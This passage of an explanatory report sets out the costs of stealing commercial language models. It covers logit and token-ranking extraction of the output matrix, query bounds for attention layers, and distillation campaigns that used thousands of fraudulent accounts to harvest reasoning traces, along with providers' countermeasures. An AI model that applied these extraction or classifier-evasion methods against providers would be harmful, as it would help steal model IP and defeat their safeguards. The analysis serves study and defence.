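| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 | 10,813,574 | $150,699 | $512 to $8,000 |
| Llama 3 70B, at GPT-4 Turbo's prices | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 | no estimate |

The last row is hypothetical, since anyone can download the weights of Llama 3 70B. The researchers used it to show what a closed model of that size might cost to attack. The output counts in the table are lower than the formula gives by about 0.1% or less. The GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate uses a width of 4,650, the upper end of the range they measured in 2024. At their preferred width of 4,096, it would fall to about $103,000.

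Most of the difference from the earlier prices comes from the number of logits. The $150,699 estimate covers about 50 billion logits at $3.00 per million, while the $512 estimate covers 410 million at $1.25 per million. Extracting the ellipsoid takes about 120 times as many logits, and each costs a little over twice as much. The 2025 estimates also assume that a customer can find the logprob of any chosen token, though by then this required workarounds.

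The number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the model's width, h, so doubling the width multiplies the number of queries by a little more than eight. The number of outputs grows with the square of h, and each output requires about h logits, since the attacker can calculate the rest from earlier outputs. Prompts must also get longer once the attacker has used every one-token prompt, which adds a logarithmic factor.

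Computing time grows even faster. Fitting the ellipsoid means solving about h²/2 equations in as many unknowns. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of that number, so the time grows in proportion to h⁶, and doubling the width h makes the calculation take 64 times as long. For a width of 4,096, storing the equations alone would take more than 500 terabytes at 64 bits per number.

Finlayson and colleagues timed the fit for widths from 8 to 256 on 64 processors. They extrapolated that it would take thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they caution that this is only a rough guide. The API prices in the table exclude this computation, so even an attacker with $16.5 million to spend on queries could not complete the fit with current methods.

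Researchers have reported making the method work only on tiny models. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated it on Pythia-14M, an open model with 14 million parameters, and Finlayson and colleagues on a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. Finlayson's group recovered the matrix closely but slightly underestimated the stretching factors, because normalization adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which leaves the hidden vectors just inside the sphere.

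Finlayson and colleagues see the difficulty as useful. Testing whether an output lies on a known ellipsoid is easy, but they know of no practical way to produce a new point on an unknown one. A provider could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party, who could then check whether a disputed output came from the provider's model.

### What token rankings reveal

An API could hide the probabilities and return only the tokens ranked from most to least likely. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, June 2026) showed that full rankings reveal W approximately. Researchers had assumed that returning only the rankings would protect it.

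Tokens whose logits rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together. With enough rankings, an attacker can estimate these correlations and, from them, the subspace that W produces. Applying the same singular value decomposition as in the 2024 attack, with each token's rank in place of its logit, revealed the width of Pythia-70M and gave an approximate copy of W.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the hidden vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and that every token's logit varies by about the same amount from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-70M, the first assumption was only roughly true, while the second held well for most tokens. The attack still worked with hidden vectors from real text, but less accurately than with simulated Gaussian ones. Even with the simulated vectors, the error fell so slowly that a near-exact copy would probably take an exponential number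 of rankings.

Shortening the list prevents the leak. Pythia-70M has a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Until the list reached about 16,000 tokens, the recovered matrix was no closer to the real one than the matrix of a sister model trained on similar data. The researchers suggest the model's width as a cautious limit on the list's length, and this limit also worked on Olmo 3 8B, a larger open model. A list of 20 tokens is far below this limit for any commercial model.

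These results complicate the earlier proposal to replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens. A customer who bans the top token, repeats the query and bans the next one will eventually obtain the whole ranking, although collecting the 65,536 rankings used in one simulated test would take about 3.3 billion queries. A provider could prevent this by limiting the number of bans. With a maximum of 300, as in OpenAI's logit bias setting, a customer could see only about the top 300 tokens in each ranking.

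### Whether deeper layers can be priced

None of these methods recovers the nonlinear layers below W. Research from 2026 gives query counts for extracting some components further down, but under conditions that no commercial API meets.

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that d² + d queries recover all the parameters of a single attention head, where d is the length of its input vectors. An attention head assigns a weight to each position in a text and adds up the contents using those weights.

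Their method first sends sequences containing one vector. That vector receives all the attention weight, so d queries reveal how the head reads content. With two vectors, the formula for the weights reduces to the one in logistic regression, and inverting it turns each answer into a linear equation. This takes one query per unknown, the same rate at which Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions in 2016. For d = 4,096, that is about 16.8 million queries, or fewer if the attention matrix has low rank, as it commonly does.

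Real transformers run many attention heads in parallel and combine their outputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the parameters of several heads are not identifiable in general, because different settings can produce identical outputs. For example, if two heads assign the same attention weights to every input, only the sum of their contributions can be determined.

*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by merging such heads and recovering the merged version. For H heads, this takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries of up to 2H + 1 vectors each. With 32 heads and d = 4,096, that is about 2.1 billion queries, or four per parameter.

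Both results assume that the attacker can submit any vectors of real numbers and read a single number computed directly from the attention layer. A commercial API accepts only tokens, and dozens of further layers transform the result before the customer sees it. Kim and Kim's main result also requires exact outputs. Under certain conditions, small errors in the outputs cause proportionate errors in the recovered parameters, but the ratio depends on the model and has no general upper limit. No provider sells the kind of query these results assume, so the query bounds cannot be converted into dollars.

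Researchers have also extended cryptanalytic extraction to other kinds of networks, including nonlinear and recurrent ones. Kim and Kim cite 2026 papers by Asselineau and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues as examples. But the activation function was only one of the five obstacles that Carlini and colleagues listed in 2024, and the other four remain.

Khilar argues that the main obstacle is a lack of information in the outputs, which no better algorithm could supply. In a toy model with a width of 64, the inputs to the second-to-last layer varied in only 8 of the 64 directions. Of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix, 1,792 (87.5%) acted only on the other 56 directions, so changing them did not affect any output. Khilar also increased the layer's internal width from 32 to 34 by adding two units that cancelled each other out, and every output stayed the same.

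The 87.5% figure follows from the choice of 8 directions out of 64, so it doesn't indicate much about how many weights would be hidden in a real model. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic architectures to future work. The attention results avoid the problem by assuming the attacker can choose inputs in every direction, which is impossible for a layer deep inside a deployed model.

Weights that never affect an output also matter less to an attacker than the percentage suggests, because a copy could have any values in their place and still match the original on every input the model can receive. Khilar's argument therefore limits recovery of the original weights but does not rule out a functionally equivalent copy. Nobody has published a method that uses queries to make such a copy of the layers below W in a commercial language model, so there is no query count from which to calculate a dollar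 cost.

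## Copying behaviour instead of weights, from 2019 to the campaigns of 2026

A company that wants to compete with another company's model needs one that writes code or answers questions about as well. It needs accuracy but not fidelity, and has little use for the other model's exact weights. Distillation is enough for this purpose. It means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and the two can differ in width, vocabulary and number of layers.

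The copier sends prompts, saves the answers and adjusts the student's parameters to raise the probability it gives each token of those answers. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61, and if training raises the probability to 0.9, the error falls to 0.11. This method needs only the text of the answers, so the restrictions on logprobs and logit bias that followed the 2024 attack don't prevent it.

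Copiers can also use the teacher to grade the student's answers, rewarding the student for high grades, or to write thousands of practice tasks.

### Early prices and what they bought

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) gives an early set of prices for copying language models. Google openly released BERT, a language model, in 2018, and developers commonly adapted it to a single task with some further training. The researchers trained target models this way, queried them with text from Wikipedia, and trained a fresh copy of BERT on the answers. They estimated the cost from Google's prices for similar text-analysis services, roughly $1 per 1,000 queries.

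| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a sentence is positive or negative | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 91.4 | 94.9 |
| Judge whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Find the answer to a question in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
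| The same yes-or-no task with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | 72.7 | 84.7 |

Scores are percentages, except on the passage task, where they measure word overlap between the given and correct answers. The yes-or-no results look better than they are, because always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. The $5 copy scored 4.7 points above that, the $516 copy 10.6, and the target 14.

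Adding queries soon stopped improving the copy. On the sentiment task, a tenth of the original number of queries, costing about $6, produced a copy with 89.6% accuracy, while ten times the original number did no better than the original number. Random strings of words also worked as queries, producing a sentiment model with 90.1% accuracy.

Withholding probabilities was also a much weaker defence than in 2016, when it multiplied the queries needed to recover a linear model by at least 50. When Krishna and colleagues trained copies on labels alone, the copies lost less than one percentage point on each of the three tasks tested. But the copies were far from equivalent to their targets. On new questions built from Wikipedia passages, the passage-reading copy's agreement with its target fell to 59.2.

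The copies were cheap partly because the attacker started from the same public model as the target and had to copy only the fine-tuning. Stanford's Alpaca, a general assistant released in March 2023, also started from an existing pretrained model, the smallest LLaMA. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues collected 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for less than $500, or about a cent per pair, and spent less than $100 training LLaMA on them. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times.

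That comparison overstated the copy's ability. Later in 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several imitators on ChatGPT's outputs for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and problem-solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that their training data did not cover heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style, which raters without time to check the facts mistook for ability. Starting from a stronger base model helped much more than adding imitation data, although data aimed at one narrow task did improve the copy on that task.

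### What reasoning traces added

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (called a reasoning trace or chain of thought) before they answer, gave copiers much more to learn from. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, but the trace shows how to reach it.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error, without R1's outputs. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues showed in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025) that far fewer examples could be enough. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini,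 and its score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. They chose those 1,000 from the 59,000 they had collected.

These results fit the exception in the 2023 study, because the data concentrated on one kind of skill and the base models were already strong. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*. Copying a general assistant takes queries across many subjects and usually a much larger budget, while a copier who wants one valuable skill can spend the whole budget on it.

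Commercial providers now usually hide the full reasoning trace and show customers a summary. Anthropic compared the two by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Students trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found that exact traces gave an advantage in coding and defensive security work, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026).

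In the Anthropic comparison, the hidden text added 8.6 points. Measuring the gain from distillation as a whole would also require the same student's score before training on any of Claude's outputs. The summaries would have added almost nothing if that score was already 70%, but would account for most of the gain if it was 40%.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed allegations in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Most of the traffic concerned coding, using software tools and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new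 model within 24 hours.

Google reported a much smaller campaign the same month. It had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

In June, Anthropic accused operators tied to Alibaba of conducting about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through nearly 25,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had described seven campaigns by Chinese labs since February. The Hacker News (2026), in *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, reported that the campaign by Alibaba-affiliated operators involved 151 million exchanges between May and July. That total may include some of the exchanges from the June allegation. The operators wanted the reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to a summary of the same article by the news aggregator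 ClawBeat (2026).

Over three months, 151 million exchanges is about 19 a second. It is also more than the 102 million queries it would take to recover W from a model with a width of 4,096 if its API returned logprobs. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so rate limits on single accounts are a weak barrier against an organization that controls thousands of them.

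The campaign against OpenAI was smaller but directly targeted hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, defines protected reasoning as the model's internal record of working through a task. OpenAI first saw the activity in early July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company counted 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation.

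OpenAI linked a core group of these users to Moonshot but published no evidence, and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment, but the article included no reply. Anthropic gave somewhat more support for its February allegations. It said account metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific DeepSeek researchers, but outsiders cannot check these records.

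China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on September 9, the day before Anthropic's September report. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and says that labs routinely use it on their own models, but the American companies object to others distilling their models without permission. In testimony to the US Senate in April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all considered the conduct a breach of their terms of service.

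How much the accused labs gained is harder to establish. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil. An article on the law and policy site Just Security concludes that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency. Both rely on the American companies' disclosures, which give the volume of traffic but not its effect on the finished models. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without Claude's outputs, and only the labs that have the data could run it.

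The number of exchanges is a poor guide to the benefit. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, but 150 times the number of examples in the 2025 experiment that used 1,000 problems. They also included grading tasks, which can help train a student model on many more answers than the teacher writes.

### What the outputs would cost

Anthropic's February post gives no token counts or dollar figures, but the list price allows a rough estimate of the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens. If each of 16 million answers had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, or $400,000. If each had 10,000 tokens, which is plausible for long reasoning, the total would be $4 million. The table applies the same calculation to each campaign.

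| Alleged operator | Exchanges | Cost at 1,000 tokens each | Cost at 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (February) | 150,000 | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| Moonshot (February) | 3.4 million | $85,000 | $850,000 |
| MiniMax (February) | 13 million | $325,000 | $3.25 million |
| Alibaba-linked (June) | 28.8 million | $720,000 | $7.2 million |
| Alibaba-affiliated (September) | 151 million | $3.8 million | $37.8 million |

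The calculation leaves out input tokens, which could cost more than the answers. A coding assistant resends the conversation and relevant files with each request. At $5 per million input tokens, 20,000 tokens of context cost $0.10, four times as much as a 1,000-token answer. Including that much context with every request would raise the February total from $400,000 to $2 million, before any discounts for repeated text. The copier also has to pay for accounts, resellers' fees, and the staff and computers needed to train the student model on the answers.

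Other factors make the estimate too high. Cheaper Claude models may have written some of the answers. Some accounts ran on stolen payment cards or stolen API keys, so other people paid the bill, and some labs bought saved conversations from resellers instead of generating them. The Hacker News also reports Anthropic's allegation that some labs secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers as training data.

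Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic by refusing distillers, 许 reports, which allows a rough check. At the same prices, a trillion tokens would cost $5 million if all were input and $25 million if all were output. At 10,000 tokens each, the 151 million exchanges would total about 1.5 trillion tokens, so the higher column is at least the right order of magnitude for the largest campaign.

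The February outputs, at $400,000 to $4 million, would cost far less than training a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, fast enough to pass $1 billion by 2027. The February outputs would cost at most 4% as much as GPT-4 and less than 1% as much as a billion-dollar run.

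However, the two sums pay for different things. The outputs do not replace the student's own pretraining, and the 2023 imitators showed that they add little to a weak base model. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, cost $5.6 million in computer time, excluding earlier experiments and staff. A lab that already has such a model can use distillation to replace part of the later, more specialized training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, similarly says that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training.

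### Defences and the price of a trace

Providers have concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure refers to reasoning tokens, so it does not cover ordinary answers, which any customer can still buy.

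Anthropic restricted which accounts and models can reuse earlier reasoning, and it runs classifiers that block attempts to extract that reasoning. It also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Since September 24 it has again charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so attackers now pay for those failed attempts. Legitimate customers also pay when a classifier blocks them by mistake, which Anthropic says happens less than 0.1% of the time.

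If copiers sent and paid for as many requests as before, a 90 to 99% cut in the reasoning tokens they obtained would make each token 10 to 100 times as expensive. A set of traces that once cost $4 million would cost $40 million to $400 million. At the upper end, a copier might do better to spend the money on its own training. But Anthropic reported only how much data copiers obtained, not what they paid. If they made fewer attempts, the price per token rose by less.

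O’Shei reports that in OpenAI's published internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success rises from about two to 500. These tests use attacks OpenAI already knows about, so a new method could bring the number down again.

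Diao and colleagues propose a defence against copying a model through many accounts. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so 50 accounts that ask the same question normally receive 50 different answers, all useful for training. Their method makes these random choices depend on the meaning of the question and on how many similar ones the account has already asked. All 50 accounts then receive the same answer, and the copier pays 50 times for one example. A customer with a single account sees no change in the quality or variety of the answers.

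In the simplest version of Diao and colleagues' theory, the extra accounts teach the student nothing more. The theory sets a bound on the gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data, and this bound shrinks with the square root of the number of distinct examples. With 50 accounts, the bound is therefore about seven times as large as it would be if each account supplied new examples. Diao and colleagues also tested the method on open models, with the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 as the teacher. The students became worse at mathematics and coding.

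Defences that hide or alter outputs make a model less useful to paying customers. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, treat this as a basic trade-off, because the outputs that make a model useful can also make it easier to imitate. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning, arguing that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

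Copiers can also train on summaries, which remain available at the ordinary price. Anthropic's student models trained only on summaries still reached 89% of the score of those trained on full traces. Copiers can also switch to another company's model, which Anthropic warns will happen unless other providers build similar defences. In late October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported growing demand from Chinese labs for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's restrictions may have contributed, but Astra was also the most powerful model OpenAI had released, which would have attracted copiers anyway.
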